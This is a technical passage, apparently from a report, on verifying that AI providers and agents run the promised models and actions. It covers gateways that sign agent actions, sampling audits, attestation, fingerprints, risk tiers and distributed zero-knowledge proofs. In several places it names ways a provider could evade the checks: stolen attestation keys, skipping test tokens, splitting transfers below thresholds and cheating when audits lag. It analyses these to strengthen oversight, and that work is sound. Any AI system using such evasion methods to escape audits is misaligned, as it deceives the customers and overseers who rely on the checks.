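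Traffic volume therefore affects how many false answers reach customers before the auditor selects one. If the bank's business grows tenfold and the auditor still takes 300 samples a day, the audit is just as likely to detect a false share of 1%, but that number rises from about 3,300 to about 33,000.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A bank can correct a wrong statement about overdraft fees the next day, but money transferred to a fraudster may be gone within minutes. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that runs some of its checks before an AI agent's action takes effect.

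In this system the model can only propose actions. A program called the gateway compares each proposal with a contract that lists what the agent may do, and signs its decision. A recorder then adds the decision to a chain of hashes, so any later change would be visible. A separate program, the only one with the necessary credentials, carries out the action only after the decision has been recorded.

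On a single desktop computer, this added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. The gateway's decision took 1.1 milliseconds and the recorder 0.8.

| Task | Without signing | With signing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 66% |
| Five actions in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 14% |
| Fifty actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4% |

The delay is nearly constant, so the percentages mostly reflect the length of the task. The delay would be negligible compared with the second or more that a language model takes to write its request. A typical log of eight events takes 1.1 kilobytes, so a million tasks a day would produce about 1.1 gigabytes of logs. Replaying a task also requires the documents and tool results that the agent read, and storing these can take 10 to 100 times as much space as the log.

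Rhodes and Kang tested the checks on 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway and 10,000 altered logs, and the validator rejected all of them. Their guarantee covers only actions that leave a record, so if another program also holds the credentials to move money, it can act without appearing in the log. A valid log shows only that the contract allowed the transfer, not that the promised model proposed it or that it was sensible.

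The bank's gateway is the same kind of program as the access-control code discussed earlier, which engineers can prove correct. The bank could combine such a proof with signed records of every transfer and later audits of the model's answers. It could also hold some transfers until a full proof is ready, if the stakes justify the wait.

### When audits fall behind

An audit queue grows whenever new jobs arrive faster than the auditor finishes them. Suppose the provider promises to prove 1% of its answers with *Sable*, which is 10,000 proofs a day. At 92.5 seconds per proof, one graphics processor makes 934 proofs a day and ten make 9,340, so with ten the queue grows by about 660 jobs a day. After a month, a newly selected answer waits about two days for its proof, and after a year it waits almost 26 days. An eleventh processor raises capacity to about 10,270 proofs a day, which keeps the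 queue short except during busy hours.

The shortfall in this example is less than 7%, and hardly anyone would notice it for the first few days. But the exposure window gets longer every day, and the provider has to keep more records because it can't delete those still awaiting a check. Dropping the oldest jobs keeps the queue short but lowers the real sampling rate. If the auditor drops jobs mainly at busy times, a dishonest provider can cheat at those times.

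The provider can prevent the backlog by adding machines or by auditing a fixed number of answers instead of a fixed percentage. With a fixed number, the audit workload doesn't rise with traffic, but the provider releases more false answers before it discovers the first one.

### Audits between rival states

Cankaya's design is for governments that expect each other to cheat and spy. Simple devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of a few hundred AI chips, so the data centre's owner can't leave a request out of the record. A company's auditor, by contrast, relies on the company's own records. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.

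Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data into a sealed set of at least three computers inside its own building, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Each computer re-runs the selected work and checks whether it follows the agreed rules, for instance whether the model is on a list of permitted ones. The computers release a short verdict only if they all agree. The only parts both states have to trust are ones without chips, such as glass fibre splitters, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

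Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a system that nobody has built. An optional check would show that a machine holds no hidden data by filling its memory with random numbers and then requiring the machine to return some of them. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives. A daily half-hour check would use about 2% of the machine's time.

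If zero-knowledge proofs become practical enough, they could replace the sealed computers. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 graphics processors that answers 17 billion requests a day. With zkLLM, one processor makes about 108 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving every request would take nearly 160 million processors. But 100 processors, or 0.05% of the fleet, can make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them are valid, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Two or three processors could make that many proofs at the speed of the best provers in late 2026.

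However, 0.028% of 17 billion requests a day is almost 5 million. That may be too few to matter if the treaty limits total computing, but more than enough for a covert influence campaign. Cankaya leaves open how much evasion would matter.

False alarms could damage an agreement as much as missed violations. A mismatch may come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the inspecting state treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement won't last, and if it accepts every excuse, the audit won't deter cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. With 11,000 checks a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would lead to about four investigations a year. At one in 6,000, the highest rate consistent with Song's tests of floating-point proofs, there would be almost two a day.

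## Matching the strength of the check to the risk

Risk-based verification scores each request by the harm a false answer could do. Low-scoring requests get a check that needs little computation, medium-scoring requests get a stronger one, and high-scoring requests get a full proof. A uniform random audit, by contrast, is as likely to check a question about overdraft fees as a decision on a large loan.

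*Towards Secure and Private AI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this approach, with two classes of request. The system would use cryptographic proofs for "critical" requests, such as medical diagnoses and large transactions, where users will accept a wait. For "general" requests, such as weather questions and spam filtering, several machines would run the same part of the model and compare results.

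### The range of checks

| Check | What the bank has to trust | Extra processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The provider | Negligible |
| Trusted hardware attestation | The chip, its maker and whoever has physical access to it | 1–3% when well tuned, up to about 40% otherwise |
| Statistical fingerprint | A mechanism that hides the prompt from the provider | A few per cent, plus the hiding mechanism |
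| Re-running by an auditor | The auditor, who sees the weights | About 1 times each answer checked |
| Refereed dispute | At least one honest, active challenger | About 1 times each answer, for every challenger |
| Cryptographic proof | Cryptographic assumptions and the verifier's code | About 40 to 95 times each answer proved |

A signed receipt identifies who gave an answer, but it is not evidence that the answer is genuine, because the party under suspicion signs it. Dispute-based checks require outsiders who can run the model, so Song considers these checks unsuitable for a single provider with secret weights.

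Under the earlier budget rule, 5% extra hardware is enough to attest every answer on a well-tuned system, re-run one in twenty, or prove roughly one in a thousand. Attestation is therefore the obvious choice for the cheapest tier, if the bank can rely on it.

### What the chip signs

Trusted hardware keeps a program and its data in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a common arrangement that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia graphics processors. When the protected system starts, the Intel processor hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash.

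The graphics processor signs its own report. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia builds a unique secret into each device, and the device derives a signing key from that secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with a list of approved values. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places this report inside the statement that the Intel chip signs, which links the two devices.

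These signatures identify the software that started, not the model that answered a particular question. To cover an answer, the protected software must also hash the weights, the question and the answer, and have the chip sign the hashes. Hashing a 14-gigabyte model takes about 15 seconds, so it makes sense to hash the weights once, when the model loads. A fresh attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds (Sharma, 2026, *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*), but a system can reuse one for about a minute.

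Few customers of commercial models can get such evidence today. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer customers attested inference, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do not document offering it.

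Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a research design in which a key server releases decryption keys only to machines that prove they started with reviewed code. The design is meant to protect weights and customers' data, not to show customers which model answered. It relies on cloud companies to secure the buildings and part of the software.

### The slowdown on current chips

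Protected computation is hardly slower than ordinary computation. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from encrypting the data and commands that pass between the main processor and the graphics processor.

Asad and Grunseid measured the delay that protection adds on the B200 graphics processor. Sending it one command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.5 without. Their test program sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and protection increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the commands into one, protection added only 4% to the time.

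The table shows that the slowdown depends heavily on the serving software. The H100 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

| Chip | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% |
| H100 | 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 17.5% |
| B200 | 229-billion-parameter model on four or eight chips, tuned | 1.5–3% |
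| B200 | One chip, standard software | 35–39% |
| B200 | Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| B300 | 120-billion-parameter model under light load | 1.1% |
| B300 | Mixture-of-experts models under heavy load | 25–28% |

Wang and colleagues divide the loss by the slower, protected speed, so they report their two results as 17.7% and 21.1%. Dividing this way is more useful for a budget because it gives the extra hardware needed to restore the original throughput. With 5% extra hardware, a provider with these H100s could attest only about a quarter of its work.

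Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss on one model by turning off a single scheduling option, so many providers could probably do much better than the standard settings. But faster chips may make the problem worse. The same software lost about 10% on a slower graphics processor and 26% on the B300, where everything was faster except the encrypted link.

### How attestation fails

In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device between a computer's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and extracted secret keys from systems protected by Intel and AMD chips. On the Intel machines, these included the keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use the attack to defeat Nvidia's attestation and run AI workloads without any protection.

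Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, also excludes them. This is reasonable for a customer worried about remote hackers, but the bank suspects the provider, who can open the machines if it owns them. A provider that rents its machines would need the cloud company's help.

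Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates one that uses only software to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP server chips. Large models raise another problem because they run on several graphics processors at once. Yin and Wang point out that a B300 customer cannot verify the software that configures the network between the processors.

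A stolen key can be used to sign any number of false statements, so a provider that obtained one could substitute a cheaper model for every attested answer. The failures would not be rare, independent events. Attestation also limits the provider to chips that support it, which Song notes do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

### Fingerprints hidden in the prompt

A statistical fingerprint is a set of output values that differ measurably from one model to another. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* obtains one from methods that let a provider run a model on a prompt it cannot read. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions and blocks attention between them and the rest of the prompt, so the model's outputs there depend only on the test tokens. The user then compares those outputs with values that a trusted party computed in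 advance.

Honest and dishonest results were far apart in the tests. Running the same model with different batch sizes changed the outputs by at most 10.9 in total. One more training step changed them by at least 471, using 8-bit weights by at least 3,499, and using a different model from the same family by at least 329,096. The recommended cut-off between honest and dishonest results is 15 to 20.

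A provider could pass this check by processing the test tokens honestly and skipping others. With a 128-token prompt, its chance of guessing all three test positions is only about 1 in 366,000, but it can skip one random token and still pass 98% of the time. To prevent this, a second version adds one of 100 secret signals to every token of the prompt and checks that a small predictor can recover the signal from the model's final values.

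The predictor is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent and the user required a match at all 128 positions, 72% of honest answers would fail. A practical version would have to tolerate some mismatches, which would let a dishonest provider skip some tokens.

The test tokens add only about 2% to the computation, but hiding the prompt adds far more. With a method that splits the work between two parties who must not collude, one token from a 7-billion-parameter model takes 22 seconds. That is over fifteen times faster than zkLLM on the same task, but slow compared with newer provers. *Sable* proves a 4,096-token run of a model more than four times as large in the time this method needs for about four tokens.

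Trusted hardware can hide the prompt with much less computation. Fingerprints would then give some protection if the attestation alone failed. But a provider with a stolen signing key could pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one, read the prompt and find the test tokens.

### AZR's score and tiers

Virani (2026), in *AZR*, combines several of these checks in a design for blockchain applications. The score for each request is

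R = αV + βA + γD,

where V, A and D each lie between 0 and 1. V is the economic exposure, meaning the money at risk divided by a fixed maximum. A is the attack surface, which rises if the provider has a poor record, its attestation is old or its answers often lead to disputes. D is the sensitivity of the data. The weights in the evaluation are α = 0.41, β = 0.29 and γ = 0.30.

| Score | Check | Assumed share of requests | Blockchain fee |
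|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Attestation | 40% | 50,000 gas |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Attestation, plus a committed record that others can dispute | 40% | 150,000 gas |
| 0.7 or more | Both of these, plus a zero-knowledge proof | 20% | 280,000 gas |

Gas is the unit the Ethereum blockchain uses to charge for computation. In the top tier, the user gets the attested answer immediately and the proof later.

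Under these weights, a request can have the maximum amount of money at stake and still get no proof. V alone contributes 0.41 to the score, so A and D must add another 0.29 for the request to get one. Suppose the bank's model is about to move $100,000, the maximum in this example. With A = 0.2 and D = 0.5, the score is 0.41 + 0.058 + 0.15 = 0.618, which is too low for a proof. Virani acknowledges that adding the three parts ignores how they interact, and leaves alternatives to future work. A simple fix would be to require a proof whenever V alone exceeds some limit.

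The middle tier may also add less protection than it seems to. If three independent challengers are each online 99% of the time, the chance that all three are offline at once is one in a million. But Virani's more cautious bound, which assumes an attacker who breaks the hardware and also bribes the challengers, is the same as the bound for attestation alone.

### What AZR demonstrates

Virani claims that the adaptive policy, AZR, always costs less than any policy that uses a single check for everything. This can't be right in general, since the average of several prices is never below the lowest of them. The proof excludes attestation for every request, which costs 50,000 gas in the paper's results, compared with 103,000 for AZR on a medium-sized language model. Relying on disputes alone costs 21,000. The proof does support the narrower claim that AZR costs less than proving everything.

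The paper reports a 61% saving over proving everything. The prices and shares in the table give an average of 136,000 gas, about half the cost of proving everything. The paper lowers this average to 103,000 by batching requests, but its batching formula adds a charge to the 136,000, so a saving of about half is easier to defend.

Virani directly measured only the attestation figures. The proving times and other fees come from earlier papers, and the four-hour proving time for a 7-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation. AZR's listed time of 48 minutes is an average over all requests, including the 80% that get no proof, so a user who needs a proof would wait the full four hours. *Sable* reports 92.5 seconds for a larger model, which makes both figures out of date. Faster proofs would let a provider send more requests to the top tier.

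There is also little evidence that the score identifies dangerous requests. Virani fitted the weights to 10,000 synthetic requests whose correct tiers came from the same policy that defines the score, and calls this validation circular. Even in this test, 4.3% of high-risk requests ended up in the middle tier. If a system received a million requests a day and 20% were high-risk, that rate would put 8,600 high-risk requests a day in the middle tier.

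The claim that AZR is the first design to choose checks by risk is also doubtful. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) had already proposed basing how often proofs are required on a transaction's value, with no proof for a one-cent query and a proof for every trade worth $1,000.

### How much checking deters cheating

An inspection game models a party that may cheat and an inspector who checks only some of the time. Let q be the chance that the inspector checks an answer, g the provider's gain from an undetected fault, and F the penalty if the inspector finds it. Cheating brings an expected gain of (1 − q)g and an expected loss of qF, so it does not pay if

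qF > (1 − q)g, or equivalently q > g / (g + F).

Suppose 990,000 of the bank's million daily requests are fee questions and 10,000 are loan decisions. A provider saves a seventh of a cent of computation by faking the answer to a fee question, but might collect a $5,000 bribe for faking a loan decision.

| | Fee questions | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one undetected fault | $0.0014 | $5,000 |
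| Penalty | $100 | $100,000 |
| Checking rate needed | 0.0014% | 4.8% |
| Checks per day | about 14 | about 476 |

At *Sable*'s 6.4 cents per proof, these 490 proofs would cost about $31 a day. Applying the higher rate to every request would take almost 48,000 proofs and cost about $3,000 a day. If the bank spread 490 proofs evenly over all requests, it would check only about five loan decisions a day, and faking a decision would be worth nearly $5,000 on average.

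The formula assumes that the provider loses its gain when caught. If it keeps the gain, as it might after a transfer the bank cannot reverse, the condition becomes qF > g, which Virani uses. For the loan decisions, this raises the required rate only from 4.8% to 5%.

Penalties have a practical limit, because a provider can't pay more than it has. If a fraud would bring in $5 million and the penalty stays at $100,000, the bank has to check 98% of such requests. At that rate, it might as well prove them all before acting on them. The bank should also fix the checking rate by contract, because the provider knows that an inspector who believes it is honest can save money by skipping checks.

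Penalties cannot deter accidental faults, such as software bugs or faulty chips, because nobody decides to cause them. A penalty may persuade the provider to test its systems more carefully, but the checks still have to find the remaining faults. If a bug spoils 1% of the fee answers, 14 checks a day will find a wrong answer only about once a week. The bank therefore also needs a random sample, such as the 300 answers a day discussed earlier. The size of that sample depends on the fault rate the bank wants to detect, not on how much anyone could gain by cheating.

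### Where the score can go wrong

The rule scores a request before the model responds. A customer may ask a routine question about fees, and the model may respond by proposing a large transfer. The bank can reduce this risk by scoring the proposed action as well as the question, and by holding the action until it passes the appropriate check.

A provider or customer who knows the rule can also stay below a threshold, for example by splitting a $100,000 transfer into twenty transfers of $5,000. Virani recognises this danger and requires a deposit that grows with the reported risk. To argue that the deposit deters under-reporting, Virani compares the penalty with the money saved on the deposit, but does not count what someone could gain by getting a fraudulent transfer past a weaker check, which could be far larger.

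The bank can make this kind of gaming harder by calculating the score itself, adding up related transfers, and requiring full proofs for a few randomly chosen low-scoring requests. If the provider has to apply the rule, it could prove that it did so correctly. *VeriRouter* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs that a service followed a committed rule when choosing which model should answer a request. The same approach could cover the choice of check, but it would not show that the rule's inputs were true.

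Small harms are harder to handle because each request is low-risk. If the provider's substitute model overstates a $5 fee by $5 in 1% of fee answers, customers could lose $49,500 a day, about as much as they would from ten of the $5,000 loan frauds. No single answer would come near the threshold for a stronger check, so the bank would have to base its sampling rate for fee questions on their combined potential losses.

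### The risk classes of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also sets duties by risk, but it classifies whole systems by their intended use instead of scoring individual requests. It bans some uses, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires certain others to disclose that they are AI, and imposes no specific duties on most of the rest. Systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness count as high-risk, whatever the size of the loan. A model that only answers questions about fees or one that moves millions between companies would probably not.

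Sharma notes that the Act requires a conformity assessment and automatic logging for high-risk systems. The assessment relies on technical documentation, test results and descriptions of how people oversee the system. Providers of credit-scoring systems can do this assessment themselves. None of these duties requires a formal proof about the model or a cryptographic proof of its answers.

Proofs could still make the required evidence more credible, since a provider can falsify an ordinary log. The daily published hash described earlier would at least prevent later changes. Scaramuzza (2025) proposes giving auditors zero-knowledge proofs, for example that an approved model produced a given result from approved data. The auditors would still have to judge whether this satisfies the law. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which designs similar proofs for bank supervision, acknowledges that trusted hardware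 is currently the industry's main way to show compliance without revealing data.

An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could comply with a requirement for attested inference within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure, which would be shortly after those dates.

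## Spreading verification over many machines

If the bank holds a large transfer until its proof is ready, longer proving means a longer delay. The provider can shorten the wait by dividing the work among several machines, and each machine may then need less memory. The total work stays the same at best and often grows.

If 24 H100s each used FlashProve on one request, instead of one H100 proving all 24 as a batch, every proof would be ready in 59 seconds instead of 221. But without the savings from batching, total processor time would rise more than sixfold, and at $2.50 an hour per H100, the price would rise from 15 cents to 98. Ethproofs, a project that compares provers for the Ethereum blockchain, estimates a proof's energy use by multiplying the number of graphics processors, their rated power and the proving time. By this formula, energy use would also rise more than sixfold.

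Splitting the work therefore doesn't let a provider prove more answers for the same money. The number of machines affects the budget rule, f ≤ b / H, only by raising H if machines duplicate work or stand idle.

### Amdahl's law

Some of the work has to happen in sequence. For example, a prover must finish its commitments before it can compute the random challenges, and someone has to put the finished parts together. Amdahl's law describes how this limits the gain. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on N machines and the rest can't, then

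speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N).

With p = 95% and N = 64, the job takes 0.05 + 0.95/64, or about 0.065, of its original time, which is a speed-up of about 15. If 95% of a 92.5-second *Sable* proof could be split, 64 machines could finish it in 6 seconds. More machines could not bring it below 4.6 seconds, because the sequential 5% takes that long.

| Machines | Speed-up, 95% parallel | Speed-up, 99% parallel | Total machine time, 95% parallel |
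|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 times one machine's |
| 16 | 9.1 | 13.9 | 1.8 times |
| 64 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 4.2 times |
| 256 | 18.6 | 72.1 | 13.8 times |

The last column assumes that the provider reserves every machine for the whole job. If idle machines can do other work during the sequential part, most of this waste disappears. The law leaves out communication time and assumes that the parallel work divides equally, so real speed-ups are usually lower.

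### Ways to split a proof

The simplest way to spread the work is to split it by request, so that each machine proves different answers and no partial proofs have to be combined. Throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of machines, but each customer waits just as long for a proof, and every machine needs enough memory for a complete proof.

To speed up a single proof, the provider can split the model by layer. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) starts from zkGPT, the earlier prover for GPT-2. On a machine with 192 cores, zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, while the model took less than a tenth of a second to run. Using more than 16 threads did not make zkGPT any faster, because the threads spent their time waiting for data from main memory.

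zkComposer divides the layers into groups and makes a separate proof for each group. The prover first commits to the values at every boundary between groups, one boundary after another. It can then work on all the proofs at the same time. With 12 groups on 192 cores, it was 4.83 times as fast as zkGPT. However, it was already 2.87 times as fast on 16 cores. Since zkGPT takes about as long on 16 cores as on 192, zkComposer itself became only about 1.7 times faster with twelve times as many cores.

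Splitting by token range as well as by layer raised the best speed-up over zkGPT to 6.84 times. Token ranges are harder to separate than layers, because attention in the second half of a text depends on keys and values from the first half. Halves of equal length also require different amounts of work, because the second half has three times as many attention scores as the first.

Splitting a proof can also save memory. zkGPT needs 240.5 gigabytes for 64 tokens and 532.4 for 256. Sanjaya and colleagues reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1 by making the partial proofs one at a time. A single machine can't get both the full speedup and the full memory saving, because proofs that run in parallel occupy its memory at the same time. Separate machines could achieve both, but these experiments used the cores of one large machine.

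### Linking the layers

A set of valid partial proofs is not enough to prove the whole model's computation. The provider could prove layer 5 for the customer's question and layer 6 for some other text, and each proof would pass. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) prevents this with commitments to the values that pass between layers. The proof for layer 5 shows that the layer's output matches a published commitment, and the proof for layer 6 shows that the layer's input matches the same commitment. A chain of hashes fixes the order of the layers. zkComposer also links its groups through shared commitments.

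The verifier still has to check every proof. NanoZK's proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes, but checking the proofs for a model as wide as GPT-2 is projected to take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads.

Most of NanoZK's reported speed at GPT-2 scale is also projected. *NANOZK*, an earlier workshop version, reported proofs in 43 seconds "on GPT-2 scale transformers". According to the revised paper, that time covers only the feed-forward part of one layer, including set-up. The revised paper projects 68 seconds for a whole layer on a graphics processor, about 14 minutes for all twelve layers in sequence, and about 2 minutes with twelve graphics processors. The largest complete layer measured was a sixth as wide as GPT-2's. The only parallel test ran one worker per proof on a single processor. The speed-up was only 2.66 times because the workers competed for the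 same cache.

Proving each layer separately also lets an auditor check only part of an answer. If the auditor picks six of twelve layers at random after the provider has published the commitments, it has a 50% chance of catching a change to one layer. Wang suggests concentrating on the layers that affect the output most. On GPT-2, with half the effort of a full check, this covers 65% of the model's total sensitivity to changes, compared with 54% for random choices. As with ReplayAudit's guided sampling, a provider that knows the ranking can exploit it.

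### Joining partial proofs into one

Recursion, which Wang's 2025 system already used, can replace many partial proofs with one. Merging 64 partial proofs in pairs takes six rounds, and each round must wait for the previous one, which adds to the sequential share of the work in Amdahl's law.

Folding merges claims before they are proved. Suppose one machine claims that 3 × 4 = 12 and another that 3 × 5 = 16. Folding multiplies the second claim by a random number, say 2, and adds it to the first. This gives 3 × (4 + 10) = 12 + 32, or 42 = 44, which is false. A false claim almost always makes the combined claim false, so the prover can fold thousands of claims together and prove only the final combined claim. Real circuits also multiply unknown values by each other, so each fold needs a correction term. The claims must have the same form, which suits a model with many identical layers. NanoZK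 leaves folding to future work.

Merging proofs does little to reduce the work of proving each part. ZKTorch, which merges proofs in a similar way and in parallel, takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *DiFR* (2025).

Alternatively, the machines can work together on one proof from the start. Each sumcheck message is a sum over a long list of values, so each worker can add up its own share and a coordinator can add the results. *Cirrus* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to prove a circuit of 33 million gates in 39 seconds on 32 8-core cloud machines. The proof is 16.6 kilobytes and takes 28 milliseconds to check.

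One of these machines alone ran out of memory beyond 4 million gates, and took more than 110 seconds to prove a circuit of that size. Proving time grows in proportion to circuit size, so a single machine with enough memory would have needed at least 880 seconds for the circuit of 33 million gates. The 32 machines were therefore about 23 times as fast as one, an efficiency (speed-up divided by number of machines) of about 70%, which is very good for a single proof. But a circuit of 33 million gates is tiny compared with one for a language model.

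Each worker exchanges only about 40 kilobytes with the coordinator, but over 71 rounds. In this test, each round had a delay of 0.3 milliseconds, so the total delay was about 0.02 seconds. If the workers were volunteers around the world and each round took 0.1 seconds, the total delay would be about 7 seconds.

### DeepProve

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest throughput for distributed proofs of complete replies. The system proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. With several machines, it reaches up to 1,855 tokens a minute. According to Lagrange, the company behind it, DeepProve splits an inference into parts, proves them on parallel machines and combines the results into one compact proof.

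The efficiency depends on which model and how many machines produced the higher figure, and the paper's abstract gives neither. The speed-up was 10.7 if the model was GPT-2 and 21.6 if it was Gemma 3. A speed-up of 10.7 would be an efficiency of 89% with 12 machines but 17% with 64.

The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. Lagrange Labs' project page, *DeepProve*, lists 67 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3 on one 24-core server with 504 gigabytes of memory. A rate of 1,855 tokens a minute would be almost 28 times as fast as that GPT-2 figure. The page lists clusters of graphics processors as a future feature.

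A better prover can increase speed more than a cluster of machines can. *Sable*'s speed on Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than 200 times the size of GPT-2, works out to about 2,660 tokens a minute on one graphics processor, although without hiding the weights.

### Sharing a network between two processors

Formal checking of a neural network is harder to split by layer, because linear bound propagation works backwards through all the layers, usually many times. If each machine held only some of the layers, the machines would have to send each other whole weight matrices at every step.

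*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods for training large models. Both split every weight matrix in half between two graphics processors.

In tensor parallelism, each processor computes with its own half and holds only half of the coefficient tables that the backward pass builds. This halves peak memory but can loosen the bounds. Finding tight ranges for the undecided units would require more communication at every step, so the researchers used interval arithmetic instead. The bounds on two-layer networks matched the single-processor bounds to within a ten-millionth, but they were off by 2.5 to 5.6 on four-layer networks and by almost 800 on a six-layer network. The looser bounds are still sound, so they can't produce a false proof, but they would prove almost nothing.

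In fully sharded data parallelism, the processors reassemble each weight matrix just before using it and discard the copy afterwards. Each processor carries out the whole calculation exactly as a single processor would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. With two processors, peak memory falls by only 34% to 39%, because each still keeps the full coefficient tables. The total arithmetic doubles, and the calculation finishes no sooner.

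| Method | Network | Peak memory on one processor | Peak memory on each of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | One hidden layer of 262,144 units | 26.8 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Fully sharded | Four layers of 8,192 units | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| Fully sharded | Eight layers of 4,096 units | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Fully sharded, with branch and bound | Six layers of 256 units | 1.537 GB | 1.541 GB |

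In the last test, which adds branch and bound, sharding saved no memory. The network's weights take only 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all the memory holds the adjustable slopes for undecided units, and every open case needs its own set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that dividing these slopes among machines is the important next step. Giving each machine fewer cases at a time would also reduce memory use, since the same test needed only 0.2 gigabytes with 512 cases at a time instead of 4,096.

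### Branch and bound on many machines

A branch and bound search parallelizes well because machines can bound its open cases independently. The machines need to communicate only to share out new cases and to stop when one finds a counterexample. Some cases close immediately and others split thousands of times, so a scheduler has to keep moving work from busy machines to idle ones.

But in the worst case, each additional undecided unit doubles the number of machines the provider needs to finish on time. Suppose a property needs 2<sup>40</sup> cases and a machine can bound 100,000 cases a second. One machine would take 127 days, and 1,024 machines could finish in about three hours. If the network has ten more undecided units and the search has to split all of them, those 1,024 machines would also take 127 days.

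Parallel search is useful for properties that a single machine almost proves before its time limit. For the hardest properties, tighter bounds help far more than adding machines.

### Audits and uneven jobs

Audits are the easiest kind of verification to spread out. Each sampled answer has its own record, so a machine can check it without results from other machines. *VeriLLM* (2025) spreads such checks over the same graphics processors that serve the model, and reports that re-running takes about 1% of the computing resources needed for inference. This is much lower than the earlier assumption that re-running takes as much as inference, probably because a checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

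The longest job limits the speed-up from adding machines. Suppose an auditor wants 300 *Sable* proofs, of which 299 cover 4,096 tokens and take 92.5 seconds each. The last covers 16,384 tokens and takes about 400 seconds. One machine would need about 28,000 seconds. With 300 machines, the 299 shorter proofs would finish in 92.5 seconds, but the audit would still take about 400 seconds, only about 70 times faster than on one machine. More machines wouldn't help unless they could split the long proof.

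With fewer machines, the order of the jobs matters. On 64 machines, the audit takes about 460 seconds if the long proof starts first, but about 770 seconds if that proof starts only after every machine has finished four short proofs.

Jobs are also uneven when an auditor re-runs training steps, because a step far from the last saved state takes longer to reach. In the ReplayAudit test described earlier, no check could re-run more than five steps, and the eight checks re-ran 34 in total. Eight machines would therefore have been at least 6.8 times as fast as one, not counting the time to load the model on each. However, the single auditor stopped at the first fault and never checked the last two steps in the sample. Machines working in parallel would probably have started on those too, which is another way that shortening the wait can increase the total work.

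### Using other people's machines

A provider without enough hardware can pay outsiders to generate its proofs. Lagrange's *ZK Prover Network Architecture* describes a network in which more than 85 operators offer machines for this purpose.

With many machines, delays become likely even if each machine is reliable. If a proof has 64 parts and each machine has a 99% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is only 53%. Giving every part to two machines raises this to more than 99%, but doubles the work. Reassigning a part only when it is late takes less work, but adds roughly the time for one part. Lagrange records each task in permanent storage so that a lost connection doesn't lose the job. Operators who miss a deadline risk losing their payment or a deposit, but the bank's customer still has to wait for the late proof.

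A machine that returns a wrong partial proof can't make a sound verifier accept a false answer, but it can make the final proof invalid. In Cirrus, the coordinator checks the final proof and looks for faulty workers only if that check fails. With 256 workers, it found at least one faulty worker in less than 4 seconds, without redoing the proof. The coordinator must first run the whole computation itself, which took 17 seconds, but it can do this while the workers are proving, so it adds no delay to a 39-second proof. With four times as many workers, the proof might take only 10 seconds, but the coordinator would still need 17 seconds before it could trace a fault.

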